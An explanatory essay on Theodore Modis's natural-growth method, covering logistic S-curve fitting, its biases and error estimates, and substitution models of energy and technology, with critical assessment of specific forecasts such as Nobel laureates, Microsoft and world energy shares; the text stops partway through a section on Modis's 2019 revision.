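# Theodore Modis's natural-growth method: forecasting technological change with logistic S-curves

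## Where the method comes from and what it claims

Theodore Modis (born 1943) is a Greek-born physicist who turned to business forecasting in the 1980s. He forecasts with one curve, the logistic curve or S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off at a ceiling. Biologists use it to describe an animal population filling a limited territory. Modis holds that anything that multiplies in competition for a limited resource follows the same curve, a process he calls natural growth, and that a forecaster who has seen enough of the curve can work out the rest. He applies this to things as different as the sales of a computer model, the spread of a new fuel and a composer's output.

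According to his short author biography on AbeBooks, Theodore Modis won a scholarship to study in the United States at eighteen, earned a doctorate in physics at Columbia University, and worked on particle-physics experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory and then at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. He left physics for Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, where he led a group of management-science consultants. Ten years later he founded a consultancy, Growth Dynamics. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he estimates that he had fitted two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years, or between 15,000 and 20,000 in total.

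Modis set out the method for general readers in *Predictions: Society's Telltale Signature Reveals the Past and Forecasts the Future* (1992). The cover text of a follow-up, *An S-shaped adventure* (2013), describes the first book's aim as "applying scientific concepts to predicting social phenomena". Growth Dynamics published the sequel, *Predictions – 10 Years Later*, which compares some of the old forecasts with newer data, including one for AIDS deaths in the United States. The sequel's date is uncertain. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) lists it under 2000, while *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists it under 2002. The sequel's title weakly supports the later year.

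### The logistic curve

Picture a fenced field with a few rabbits in it. The more rabbits there are, the more young they have. But the grass is limited, and as the field fills up fewer of the young survive. The simplest equation that contains both effects is

dN/dt = αN(1 − N/M)

Here N is the number of rabbits at time t, and dN/dt is the number the population gains per unit of time. M is the ceiling, the largest number of rabbits the field can feed. Modis also calls it the niche capacity, from the ecologist's word for the room a species can fill. The growth rate α is the rate at which rabbits multiply while the field is almost empty. The bracket is the share of the field that is still free. Modis describes the rate of growth as proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains.

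Suppose the field can feed 1,000 rabbits and α is 0.2 per month. A population of 10 will grow by about two rabbits in the next month. At 500, the population will be growing at a rate of 50 a month. At 990, the rate will be back to about two a month, because there is room for only ten more.

To get from this equation to the curve, divide both sides by N(1 − N/M) and integrate. The left side becomes ln[N/(M − N)] and the right side αt plus a constant. If we write that constant as −αt0, we have

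ln[N/(M − N)] = α(t − t0)

and solving for N gives

N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

The symbol t0 is the midpoint in time, when the exponential term equals 1 and N is therefore half of M. M sets the curve's height, t0 its date and α its steepness, and these three numbers determine the whole curve. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/α, which is 22 months for the rabbits.

Growth per unit of time, plotted on its own, makes a bell shape, which Modis calls the life cycle. It is the derivative of the curve above:

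dN/dt = αM / [(1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))(1 + e^(α(t − t0)))]

The bell curve peaks at the midpoint at αM/4, or 50 rabbits a month in the example. For a product, the life cycle is the number of units sold each quarter and the S-curve is the running total. The bell is symmetrical, so Modis (1992) could write in *Predictions* that "from half of a growth process one can intuitively predict the other half". The symmetry comes from the equation, though, so a forecaster can rely on it only if the real process follows the equation.

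Early growth looks exponential because, while N is tiny beside M, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to approximately dN/dt = αN, which is growth by a constant percentage. In a table that Modis gives, the exponential is only 11% above the logistic when the logistic has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and 15% above at 13% of the ceiling. By the midpoint it is twice as high. Data from the first tenth of a process therefore give very little information about where the ceiling is, which is a problem for anyone fitting the curve. This is also relevant to Modis's later argument against a technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological change escapes human control or prediction.

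### From populations to fuels

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838 to describe population growth. It was then neglected until Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered its uses in the 1920s, as *S-curve networks and an approximate method for estimating degree distributions* (2010) recounts. In his subsection of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey by many contributors, Modis credits Alfred Lotka with showing in 1925 that man-made products spread through society along S-shaped paths like those of biological populations. The neighbouring subsection, by Mariangela Guidolin, covers Frank Bass's 1969 model, the version that became standard in marketing. Bass separated the people who adopt a product first from those who imitate them. The plain logistic includes only the imitators, so it describes how a product spreads once it exists but not how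 it gets started, because a population that starts at zero stays at zero.

J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry of General Electric applied the equation to one technology replacing another, in a paper of 1971. If F is the newcomer's share of the market, their rule is

(1/F) dF/dt = α(1 − F)

which is the rabbit equation with a ceiling of 1. This is a real simplification. Nobody has to estimate the ceiling, since no product can take more than the whole market, and ln[F/(1 − F)] plotted against time gives a straight line that two numbers describe.

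Cesare Marchetti, who worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, applied this rule to energy and presented the result in a Moscow lecture in November 1974. The printed version, *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (Marchetti, 1975), starts from what he called an iconoclastic hypothesis, that wood, coal, oil and gas are commodities competing for a market, "like different brands of soap". He reported that two constants per fuel were enough to fit more than a century of American data, and that the trends had continued through wars, depressions and large swings in energy prices. He concluded that an energy source's destiny seemed "completely predetermined in the first childhood". In his view, for example, oil's share of American energy in 1965 had been settled thirty years earlier.

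Some of those who saw the curves told Marchetti that he should explain them before using them. He rejected this in principle, answering that the only reason to accept a rule as a law is that it passes the tests people put it to. He pointed to thermodynamics, which is true of heat and pressure whatever one believes about molecules. A few years later, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, called the logistic an "invariant" and based its predictive power on how well it organised past data and how little political and economic upheavals disturbed the pattern. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few fuels. The comparison with thermodynamics also makes it seem better supported than it is, since physicists can repeat an experiment on a gas as often as they like, while the world changes its fuels only once. Later energy data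 did depart from the pattern.

### What Modis kept and what he questioned

Modis adopted most of this outlook, including the suspicion that people steer events much less than they think. He wrote that marketers "believe they are shaping the future" but that their promotions and new designs only compensate for changes in the environment and keep sales on the established course. He compared these efforts to the way a body sweats and shivers to keep its temperature steady.

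Modis was more careful than Marchetti about when the curve applies. He recalls suggesting to Marchetti that anything that grows will fit a logistic. Marchetti replied, "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis took this as a provocation. He argued that a natural law needs more than a good fit, and that the forecaster should be able to name a species that can multiply, a niche of finite size, and competition for that niche. "Species" here means whatever multiplies, and it has to stay the same kind of thing throughout. He therefore thought the Soviet Union was a better candidate than the United States, because it appeared at a definite moment and its mix of cultures hardly changed, whereas immigration kept changing the United States.

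It is not obvious what multiplied in the Soviet case or what the limited resource was. But Modis waives his requirement to identify these when the data already follow a large section of an S-curve well, letting the forecaster infer natural growth from the fit alone. This is close to Marchetti's position, though Modis says he would be more confident if he could identify the species.

The two men also disagreed about the poet Shelley, who drowned at 29. Modis had fitted a curve to the running total of Shelley's poems and found a ceiling at twice the number he wrote, which suggested that he died with half his work undone. At a conference in 1989, Marchetti told admirers that people die when, and only when, they have exhausted their creativity, even if the death looks like suicide or an accident. "There are no accidents", he said. Modis recalls that when he confronted Marchetti with Shelley's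 case, Marchetti did not argue and was willing to allow for exceptions.

### The claim to be a natural law

In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis (2024) claims that because the logistic function describes a natural law, it can produce "more accurate longer-term forecasts than simple curve-fitting techniques". He restricts the claim to physical quantities such as units sold or energy consumed, since prices move with inflation and speculation. Van Gogh's paintings, for example, are now worth fortunes although he died poor and the art has not changed.

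The reasoning behind the claim is sensible. Knowing why a set of points lie where they do helps a forecaster predict the next one, whereas fitting a convenient function to them gives no particular reason to expect the next point to land on it. Modis makes the same complaint about people who extrapolate exponentials, saying that they rely on mathematical functions instead of natural laws, and that an exponential is only the first part of such a law.

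Modis moves from description to forecast by assuming that natural growth runs to completion. He writes that no niche in nature was ever left partly filled under natural circumstances, so a process that is halfway up its curve will go on to the top. He presents this as a known fact and cites no survey of niches to support it. He uses "natural circumstances" to mean every type of event that occurred during the period the data cover. When marketers asked what would happen to a sales forecast if a rival brought out a powerful new product, he asked how often rivals had already done so. They said many times, so he counted such launches as natural circumstances whose effects were already reflected in the curve. A nuclear war would not count as one.

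This definition is useful because it stops a forecaster from blaming a missed forecast on the ordinary course of business. Elsewhere Modis was less strict with himself. Modis (1992) discussed replacements that had strayed from their expected lines, and observed that economists or meteorologists would respond to such evidence by changing the model. He held that the theory of natural growth is fundamental, and that a deviation has to be explained by the way someone used it. On that reading, no failed forecast could ever count against the law. Fifteen years later, Modis seemed less comfortable with this position. He remarked that "a law that becomes violated is not much of a law", and admitted that later data had overturned some forecasts from excellent fits.

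The step from rabbits to products is the weakest part of the case. Before a rabbit population reaches its limit, one can measure the grass and estimate how many animals the field will feed. For minicomputers or poems there is usually no independent measure of the ceiling, M, so the forecaster estimates it from the same points he is trying to extend. The equation also assumes that M and α stay constant, which is plausible for rabbits in a fenced field but much less so for products in a market. The curve's success in ecology is therefore not enough reason to trust it for sales figures unless it also forecasts those well.

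### How far he took it

Modis stretches "competition" to cover diseases competing for victims and even possible accidents competing to happen. The cases in *Predictions* are correspondingly varied. One is an infant's growing vocabulary, where the niche is presumably the stock of words in use around the child. Another extends the curve backwards in time. Modis fitted a curve to the voyages of Western exploration, treating the number of missing early voyages as an unknown. The best fit led him to conclude that about fifteen attempts, give or take three, had failed before Columbus, the first around 1340. This is clever, but fifteen is the number of voyages that would complete the curve, and only documents could show that they took place.

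Modis also fitted a curve to Mozart's works and suggested that the composer may have exhausted his creative potential by his death at 35. Some listeners hear in the "Dissonance" quartet of 1785 the direction Mozart would have taken had he lived. Modis thinks this unlikely, because Mozart's productivity was already waning in the early 1780s and the public of the day would have rejected such music. The Mozart and Shelley examples show that the method can fit either outcome. If the curve has flattened when an artist dies, Modis can conclude that the artist was finished, and if it hasn't, that the death was an unnatural interruption, but neither conclusion can be checked.

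The most ambitious claim is that prosperity and depression alternate in a 56-year cycle, along with waves of violence and achievement. The link to the logistic is the cascade, a series of S-curves in which each new one starts as the last levels off. Growth then alternates between fast and slow, and Modis found that with the right spacing the life cycles add up to a regular wave. But barely four such cycles fit between the start of the Industrial Revolution and 1992, too few to establish the period to the nearest year. Modis later noted evidence that these long waves may be departing from their regular pattern.

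Other researchers have used the approach for more ordinary purposes. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011), a study of Facebook's valuation, quotes Modis's general statement of the law and forecasts the number of users with a logistic curve instead of an exponential one.

Reviewers in 1992 found *Predictions* more entertaining than convincing. Publishers Weekly compared it to "an intellectual parlor game". Kirkus Reviews asked whether the theory works and answered "Maybe, in some cases", complaining of selective data and too little allowance for chance. Specialists were warmer. Harold Linstone, who edited *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, called it the most delightful book on forecasting he had come across in a very long time, though Modis had been on that journal's advisory board since 1991. The sociologist Kenneth Land reviewed it for *Science* in February 1993 under the title "S-Curves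 Everywhere". He judged Modis's evidence on long cycles and the clustering of innovations more extensive and compelling than that of Nikolai Kondratieff or Joseph Schumpeter, the economists who had made those ideas famous.

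## Fitting an S-curve to a single process

Modis fits a curve in five steps, each of which requires some judgement by the forecaster. He names the species and its niche, decides whether to use running totals or figures for each period, finds the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint that best match the data, corrects the ceiling upwards, and gives the result a margin of error.

### The steps

For a product, the species is the unit sold and the niche is all the units the market will ever buy. Both are harder to identify when a company sells several similar models. If customers hardly distinguish between two of them, they share one niche, and Modis advises forecasters in *Predictions* to consider their combined sales.

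Next, the forecaster chooses whether to fit a running total or the size at each date. Sales of a new product should be fitted as a running total, because the market for it eventually fills up. For the growth of the Internet or the world's population, the forecaster should fit the size at each date. Some cases are less clear. Modis illustrated this in 2007 with Microsoft, whose revenue figures give very different forecasts depending on whether the company is a passing phenomenon, like a fad on a longer timescale, or here to stay. If it is a passing phenomenon, the running total of its revenue should follow the S-curve, and its quarterly revenue should rise, peak and fall back towards zero. If it is here to stay, the quarterly revenue itself should follow the S-curve and then hold steady at the ceiling.

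Modis preferred the first forecast and thought Microsoft's niche might well be half full, which would put the peak at about 2007. The company's revenue then grew from about $51 billion in financial year 2007 to about $245 billion in financial year 2024, far more than inflation can explain. Modis had made his forecast on the condition that Microsoft did not change so much that it became a different species. A defender could say that its move into cloud computing was such a change, but the condition would have been hard to apply in 2007.

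The third step is the fit itself. Modis looks for the curve that minimises a quantity called chi-square:

χ² = Σ [(Ni − N(ti)) / σi]²

Here Ni is the observed value at time ti, N(ti) is the curve's value at that time, and σi is the uncertainty of the observed value. A computer adjusts M, α and t0 to make the sum as small as possible. Dividing by σi gives more weight to the points that the forecaster trusts more. Modis (2013), in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, did the fitting with Excel's Solver and added a constant C to the logistic, a "pedestal" on which the curve can sit when early data are missing.

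Choosing σi is difficult because it has to include how far a figure may stray from the natural-growth pattern, as well as any error in the records. The number of Nobel prizes awarded during the Second World War, for example, is undisputed but was far below the trend. For sales or an artist's output, Modis admits that a forecaster can make only a rough estimate of σi. Records can also be revised. When he returned to his curve for American AIDS victims after ten years, some of the old figures had been restated by as much as 80%. For GDP he approximated the uncertainty by the average distance of the points from the fitted curve. This is practical but circular, since it assumes that the curve is right in order to measure the scatter around it.

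Running totals cause another problem, because they look smoother than the process behind them. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 machines and sells 300 in the next quarter, when the curve predicted 400. Sales are 25% below the forecast, but the running total is off by only about 1%. A curve that passes close to every cumulative point may therefore fit the quarterly sales poorly.

### Why the ceiling comes out too low

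Modis warns that all fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as possible. This low-ceiling bias gets worse as the data get noisier. It arises partly because M and α can compensate for each other. The field in the previous section feeds 1,000 rabbits, and its population starts at ten with a growth rate of 0.2 a month. If the field fed only 500 and the growth rate were 0.207, the population would stay within about 2% of the original curve for the first year. Modis also found in his simulations that faster growth went with a lower ceiling, and he compared this to a candle burning at both ends.

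This explains why the ceiling is uncertain, but not why estimates should usually be too low. Modis presents that tendency as something he has found in practice. Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), found the same tendency in simulated data. Standard fitting techniques produced ceiling estimates that varied widely and were too low on average, and the bias could persist even when the data covered 30% of the curve.

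To correct for fits that put the ceiling too low, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, usually the one that gives most weight to recent data. He adds that this must be "within reason". The correction goes in the right direction but may not be the right size, and two careful forecasters could choose different ceilings. Wagenvoort's more systematic method starts from the growth rate and the noise, which standard techniques estimate with little bias, and uses them to generate artificial data with a known ceiling. Fitting curves to these data shows how far short the estimates fall, and the forecaster can then adjust the real estimate accordingly.

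### A minicomputer and some missing voyages

The first computer model Modis tried the method on at Digital was the VAX 11/750, one of the company's early successful minicomputers. He fitted an S-curve to the running total of units sold, quarter by quarter, and concluded in 1985 that the product was nearing the end of its life. Most of the marketers strongly disagreed. They planned to advertise and repackage the machine, and thought seasonal effects could explain some of the recent low sales. But sales over the next three years followed his curve.

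The graph in *Predictions* has 28 quarterly points, covering seven years of sales, and all are quite close to the curve. Digital launched the machine only in late 1980, so some of the points must come from after Modis made his forecast. Those later points show that the forecast succeeded, but not how well the curve fitted the data he had at the time.

Modis took the outcome as evidence that promotion, price and competition had been present throughout the product's life and had no special effect at any one time. The forecast deserves credit because he made it in advance and against the opinion of people who knew the product. His explanation is less secure, because although the new promotions did not lift sales above the curve, we don't know how far sales would have fallen without them. We also can't tell from the VAX, which Modis calls a showcase, how often the same procedure went wrong.

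Modis used the same procedure, with one more unknown, to estimate that about fifteen voyages before Columbus, give or take three, went unrecorded. The running total of known voyages would then be too low by that number throughout, so the pedestal C would be about −15.

He argued that this is no different from ordinary forecasting, because the start of a logistic curve looks like its end if one turns the graph upside down and reverses time. The equation does have this symmetry, but the answer for the voyages depends entirely on exploration having sped up in the same way as it later slowed down. The uncertainty of three describes how well the curve determines the missing number if exploration was logistic, and doesn't include the chance that it wasn't.

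### How large an error to expect

Uncertainty had always been critics' most serious objection to S-curve forecasts. Modis and Alain Debecker tried to measure it in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They used a computer program to generate artificial "historical" data by randomly shifting points along a known S-curve. They then fitted a new curve to the shifted points by minimising chi-square and checked how closely it matched the original. They varied the number of points, the size of the random errors and the share of the curve they covered.

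The resulting tables let a forecaster look up the uncertainty of M, α and t0. The study's rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error on the ceiling will be less than 20% with 90% confidence.

Modis's later descriptions of the study differ slightly from the original paper. The paper's abstract reports some 35,000 fits, while *Predictions* and the 2007 article report 40,000 or more. The confidence level is 90% in the paper and the book, but 95% in the 2007 article. The paper is the best authority on its own results, so 90% is the safer figure. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range of ±20% at 90% confidence becomes about ±24% at 95%, so the difference is not large.

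Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, shows what the tables give in practice. For American oil from conventional wells, where he judged 85% of the curve complete, the error on the ceiling was ±2.8% at 95% confidence. For the world's annual energy consumption, at 70% of the curve, it was ±14% at 90% confidence. For American oil from fracking, at only 30%, it was ±30% at 95%. (Fits made before the midpoint need separate treatment.)

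Attaching any error at all is an improvement on many business forecasts, and Modis is right to insist on stating the confidence level as well. He points out that an error of ±10% usually refers to 68% confidence, which means the forecast will miss by more than that about one time in three. But Debecker and Modis drew every artificial data set in their simulation from a logistic curve, so their tables show only how far noise can mislead a forecaster who has already chosen the right equation. This limits everything Modis does with the simulation, because it can't account for the risks that sales will follow some other curve or that the ceiling will move, which are often larger.

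A forecaster can correct for low-ceiling bias by making several fits and keeping the highest ceiling. The program did not do this, so the error in the table may not apply exactly to the ceiling he reports.

### The dispute over Nobel laureates

Modis fitted a logistic to the running total of American Nobel laureates from 1901 to 1987. *Statistical Framework* (2024), a paper on the geography of the prizes, recounts that the fit was excellent and implied that Americans would win fewer prizes in future. The curve predicted about 235 American laureates by the end of 2002, but there were 270.

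Golden and Zantek (2004), in *Inaccurate forecasts of the logistic growth model for nobel prizes*, fitted the logistic themselves by nonlinear least squares and concluded that the earlier model had predicted too few American prizes. They checked their solution using several optimisation methods and different starting values, which makes a faulty computer routine a less likely explanation for the miss.

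In his 2007 reply, Modis gave the shortfall as 18% after ten years, even though he had corrected for low-ceiling bias. (The figures of 235 and 270 imply a shortfall of 13% after fifteen years, so the two accounts probably use different counts or dates.) He wrote that the natural law had not been violated and that he "had simply been unlucky". He added that Golden and Zantek had failed to notice that 18% was smaller than the expected error for 95% confidence and an uncertainty of 10% per point.

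This reply is fair on the numbers. The miss falls within the range even under the stricter reading of the rule, ±20% at 90% confidence. If errors follow a normal distribution, an error of 18% or more would occur about one time in seven, which is ordinary bad luck.

However, the rule concerns the final ceiling, and Modis's wording suggests that the 18% refers to the number of laureates ten years later. The error should be much smaller at an early date than at the ceiling, because the curve has had less time to diverge from the data. In his own energy forecasts, the ceiling for world consumption has an error of ±14%, but the value for 2030, twelve years into the forecast, has an error of only about 4% upwards and 6% downwards. By that standard, an 18% error after ten years is much worse than Modis implies.

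The very first step is also a problem, because it's hard to see why the total number of American laureates should have a ceiling when the committees award new prizes every year. Modis later replaced the single logistic with a pair of Volterra–Lotka equations, in which two populations each grow logistically and also affect one another's growth. He fitted these to Americans and all other nationalities, with data to 2009. *Statistical Framework* reports that, according to the fit, each group would win about half of all future prizes. If so, the American total will keep rising for as long as there are prizes, and any fixed ceiling will eventually be too low by more than any stated error. A mistake about the niche therefore seems a better explanation for the original forecast's failure than bad luck.

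### A test on 120 technologies

To judge whether the logistic is a good forecasting tool, one needs to test it on many processes rather than a handful, using data left out of the fit. Wagenvoort and his co-authors assembled 120 historical growth records, some going back centuries, and compared several kinds of S-curve on them.

They found that technologies follow S-curves with considerable regularity, which supports Modis's general approach. But the growth was systematically asymmetric. A Bertalanffy–Richards curve, a more flexible S-curve whose two halves need not mirror each other, predicted out-of-sample data better than the logistic and explained nearly 95% of the variation across technologies. This undermines Modis's claim that half of a growth process lets one predict the other half, because a forecaster who assumes symmetry will get the second half of an asymmetric curve wrong even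 with perfect data on the first.

Wagenvoort's ranges are also far wider than Modis's. His central forecast for world solar power in 2050 is roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. For wind the range is 4 to 17. The method behind these ranges gave probabilities that matched the outcomes well when tested on past data, though the ranges look less impressive than an error of ±14% or ±30%.

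The sample includes only records that covered a complete S-curve. This restriction makes sense for learning the shape of the curve, but it means the 120 cases can't be used to test Modis's other claim, that a process which has started up its curve will go on to the top. A technology that stalled halfway would have had little chance of being included.

### Could anything refute the law?

The clearest case of Modis inferring natural growth from a close fit is his work on American GDP per person, where he called the goodness of the fit his "ultimate argument" for using the logistic. He found that GDP per person in current dollars had followed the curve for 80 years and was 77.6% of the way to a ceiling of about $64,000. But by 2023 it was above $80,000.

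Modis has since excluded economic indicators and prices from natural growth. If he is right, a quantity that was not growing naturally fit an S-curve extremely well for 80 years. A good fit is therefore much weaker evidence of a natural law than he had supposed.

Modis excuses a missed forecast only when the cause lay outside "natural circumstances", meaning that it was of a kind that never occurred in the period the data cover. A forecast could therefore refute the law if it missed by more than its stated error when no new kind of event had occurred. This is a reasonable criterion, and it makes the law testable in principle.

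In practice, the curve often determines whether an event counts as new enough to matter. In the GDP study, Modis treats the Second World War as an insignificant glitch in America's growth but as a break in Germany's, which he describes with one curve before the war and another after it. He had thought that German reunification might be a "mutation" large enough to invalidate a logistic description, but decided that it apparently wasn't, because the data showed only a minor deviation. These descriptions may all be correct, but a forecaster who classifies events by their effect on the curve can't then use that classification to excuse a poor fit.

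American oil raises the same problem. Production closely followed the logistic's bell-shaped life cycle until about 2008, when the process was 80% complete, and then fracking sent it sharply upwards. Modis calls fracking a mutation, separates its output from that of conventional wells, and fits a curve to each. He lists "major technological breakthroughs" alongside wars and "inappropriate" government decisions as causes of deviation. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a rival's powerful new product is a natural circumstance. The oil data go back to 1920, and drillers must have introduced plenty of new techniques since then. Separating the two kinds of oil may well give better forecasts, but anyone who relied on the original curve in 2008 underestimated how much oil America would produce.

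Modis writes that a forecaster's ultimate test is how good his forecasts are, and the law could be tested the same way. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster would have to write down the species, the type of data, the margin of error and the events that would excuse a miss. Any one miss could be bad luck, but over many forecasts about one in ten outcomes should fall outside a 90% range. If three or four in ten did, luck would be a poor explanation. Modis was well placed to make this count because he had made thousands of fits. His sequel revisited some of the old forecasts, but a fair count would need all of them, including the failures.

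## Forecasting how one technology replaces another

A forecaster who predicts a product's market share instead of its sales doesn't have to estimate a ceiling. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, reported that their share equation fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well. Modis adopted their method, along with the extension to several competitors that he learned from Marchetti.

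### The two-competitor test

If f is the newcomer's share of the market, Fisher and Pry's equation plots as the straight line

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α(t − t0)

Its slope is the growth rate α, and it crosses zero at the midpoint t0, when each technology has half the market.

Modis explains the test with two hamburger stands. A rival opens across the street from yours and displays the number of hamburgers he has sold. You count your own sales from the day he opened and divide his total by yours. This ratio equals f/(1 − f). You plot it on semilogarithmic paper, so you don't have to calculate the logarithm. If the points form a rising straight line, Modis suggests you start looking for another business. If the trend flattens, or the points form no clear line, your rival will probably not take all your customers. It would be safer to plot each week's sales as well, because running totals respond slowly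 when trade changes.

Suppose a new product goes from 5% to 10% of its market in three years. The logarithm rises from ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 to ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, so the slope is about 0.25 a year. At that rate, the logarithm takes about 9 more years to reach zero, which corresponds to a 50% share. Since 90% is as far above zero as 10% is below it, the product needs about 18 years to go from 10% to 90%. If it instead kept gaining five points every three years, it would take 24 years to go from 10% to 50%. If its share kept doubling every three years, it would reach 100% in about ten.

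The slope is sensitive to errors when shares are small. The product needs 12 years to reach half the market if the first figure should have been 6%, but less than 7 years if it should have been 4%.

Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new technology has a few percent of the market, it will go on to take all of it. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned that the first few percent can mislead, because investors push a new technology hard at the start and growth slows when it has to support itself financially. The slowdown usually came at a share of 2% or 3%, but natural gas sometimes kept up its early pace until 10%. Fisher and Pry's test also can't identify which inventions will get started. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, which was more convenient than QWERTY but never caught on.

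Modis applied the test to American oil in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, which first appeared in 2019. From 2000 to early 2018, fracking's share of production followed a fairly straight line and passed 50% at the end of 2015. Extending that line would take the share towards 100%. But Modis also forecast volumes with a separate S-curve for each kind of oil, and these imply that fracking's share would be 73% in 2020, 49% in 2030 and under 1% in 2050. He doesn't reconcile the two forecasts, and neither has been accurate so far. Fracking supplied about 64% of American oil in 2023, and total production in 2024 was about 4.8 billion barrels, whereas he had forecast 2.9 billion for 2025.

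### Several competitors at once

Energy markets usually have more than two competitors. If coal, oil and gas each followed its own S-curve, their shares would not add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore let every fuel but one rise or fall logistically. The remaining share always goes to the oldest fuel that is still growing, a rule that Marchetti called "first in, first out".

Suppose coal has 30% of the market, gas has 15% and oil has the other 55%. On the logarithmic plot, coal's line falls by 0.033 a year and gas's rises by 0.042. After twenty years coal has 18% and gas 29%, which leaves 53% for oil. After forty years coal has 10%, gas 49% and oil 41%. Oil is then past its peak, although nobody fitted a curve to its decline.

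Oil must eventually start following a falling straight line so that gas can take over the remaining share. Marchetti and Nakicenovic make this switch when the ratio of curvature to slope in oil's line reaches a minimum. They chose this criterion because it had worked in several past substitutions, and did not derive it from any theory of markets.

Under Marchetti and Nakicenovic's rules, a new energy source has no effect on one that is already in decline. They later tried a much faster growth rate for nuclear power and found that the declining fuels hardly responded, which they called "very refreshing, if unexpected". But this result follows from the model's rules, so it is not evidence about how real coal producers would fare against nuclear power.

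Their best evidence is a test in which they fitted the world's energy shares using only data from 1900 to 1920 and extended the curves to 1970. The error for natural gas, which had 2% of the market in 1920, was about seven percentage points by 1970, and the other fuels stayed closer to their curves. That is a very good result for a period that included a depression and a world war. The test is much stronger evidence than a close fit to the whole record, though it was not fully independent because they had worked out the rules from historical cases.

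### Why shares can be steadier than volumes

Germany's total energy use fluctuated widely between the two world wars and ended no higher than it began. Yet Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that war, depression and partition had relatively little effect on each fuel's share.

There is a simple reason why this can happen. Write x for the amount of the new fuel sold and y for the amount of the old one, so that f/(1 − f) = x/y. Suppose both grow and shrink with the economy at a rate g(t), which can vary as wildly as it likes, but each also has a constant rate of its own, a for the new fuel and b for the old one. Then

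d/dt ln(x/y) = [g(t) + a] − [g(t) + b] = a − b

The economy cancels out, and the plot is a straight line with slope a − b. In their 1978 summary, Marchetti and Nakicenovic reported a fuller version by their colleague V. Peterka. He assumed that in the long run an industry must pay for its growth from its own profits, so differences in profit drive differences in growth. Working with shares let him eliminate the market price and focus on differences in production costs and investment.

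A constant difference in growth rates is therefore enough to produce the straight line, even without a species filling a niche. A good fit thus does little to support Modis's natural law in particular. The cancellation also fails when an event affects one fuel more than another. Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought that even the oil price rises after 1973 would not change the rates of substitution, because the prices of other fuels would quickly adjust, but they admitted that this was only a hypothesis.

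Steady trends in market share can also distract a forecaster from changes in the market as a whole. Modis describes how diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam in the United States and the Soviet Union along parallel lines, ten years apart. But in America, road transport was replacing the railways at the same time, and by 1950 the country had seven times as much road as track. A maker of diesel locomotives could have forecast its market share perfectly and still badly overestimated its sales.

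### The world energy forecast

Gross and Needham (2026), in *Toward a New Energy History*, count Marchetti's graph of world energy among the most iconic pictures in their field. It showed coal replacing wood, oil replacing coal and gas replacing oil, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was "as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock". In the graph, each new fuel took about a hundred years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, which corresponds to an α of about 0.046 a year.

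The pattern did not last. According to *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008), Marchetti's model predicted that oil would supply 25% of the world's energy around 2000, gas 52% and coal 10%. The actual shares were about 37%, 25% and 25%. These are large errors for a forecast made only about 25 years earlier, and the model also wrongly ranked gas above oil. The forecast for Germany was worse. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected oil to have virtually disappeared as a primary energy source there by 2000, but it still supplied nearly 40%.

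The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, whom Devezas and colleagues quote, argued in 2000 that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the energy system. In Smil's view, many forces began to reshape the system after 1973, and the shares of energy sources became largely stable instead of following the old pattern of substitution. He pointed to the revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, Japan's slowdown, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's improving efficiency.

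China also shows why the shares stopped behaving regularly. The cancellation works only if growth increases the use of all the fuels together. When a country that runs mainly on coal grows much faster than the rest of the world, coal's share of world energy rises even if no country switches back to coal. Marchetti's model treated the world as a single market, so it could not include this effect.

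Modis accepted that the old picture was "unquestionably no longer valid", but he traced the first deviations, in coal and gas, to the mid-1960s. If he is right, the oil crisis of 1973 can't have started them, though later events could still explain why the shares never returned to their lines. Other supporters of the logistic had assumed for years that the shares would return.

In response, Modis kept the substitution model but changed the competitors. He combined coal and oil into one competitor because they are the most polluting fuels and public concern about the environment was growing. Devezas and colleagues had combined oil and gas, because companies find and extract them in similar ways and often send both through pipes. They also treated energy efficiency as a competitor. If the world gets 1.5 times as much economic output from each unit of energy as before, they cut a fuel's 45%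 share to 30% and credit the other 15 percentage points to efficiency. Modis objected that this method depends on unreliable estimates of world economic output.

Both groupings are reasonable, and both produced straighter lines. But there are many ways to group half a dozen energy sources, and Modis says he looked for combinations that would give straight lines, so finding one is weak evidence that the model is right. Some energy sources also help each other. Gas-fired power stations, for example, can lose sales to wind farms on windy days but become more valuable on still ones. Robinson, in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, warned that simple competitive models mislead because complementary technologies are probably as important as competing ones.

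### Modis's two revisions

In his 2019 paper, Modis forecast little change in the world's energy mix. Coal would gain slightly on oil, and the two together would still supply 56% of energy in 2050. Renewables (wind, solar, geothermal, biomass and waste) would take share only from nuclear power, overtaking it in the late 2030s and reaching about 5% by 2050.

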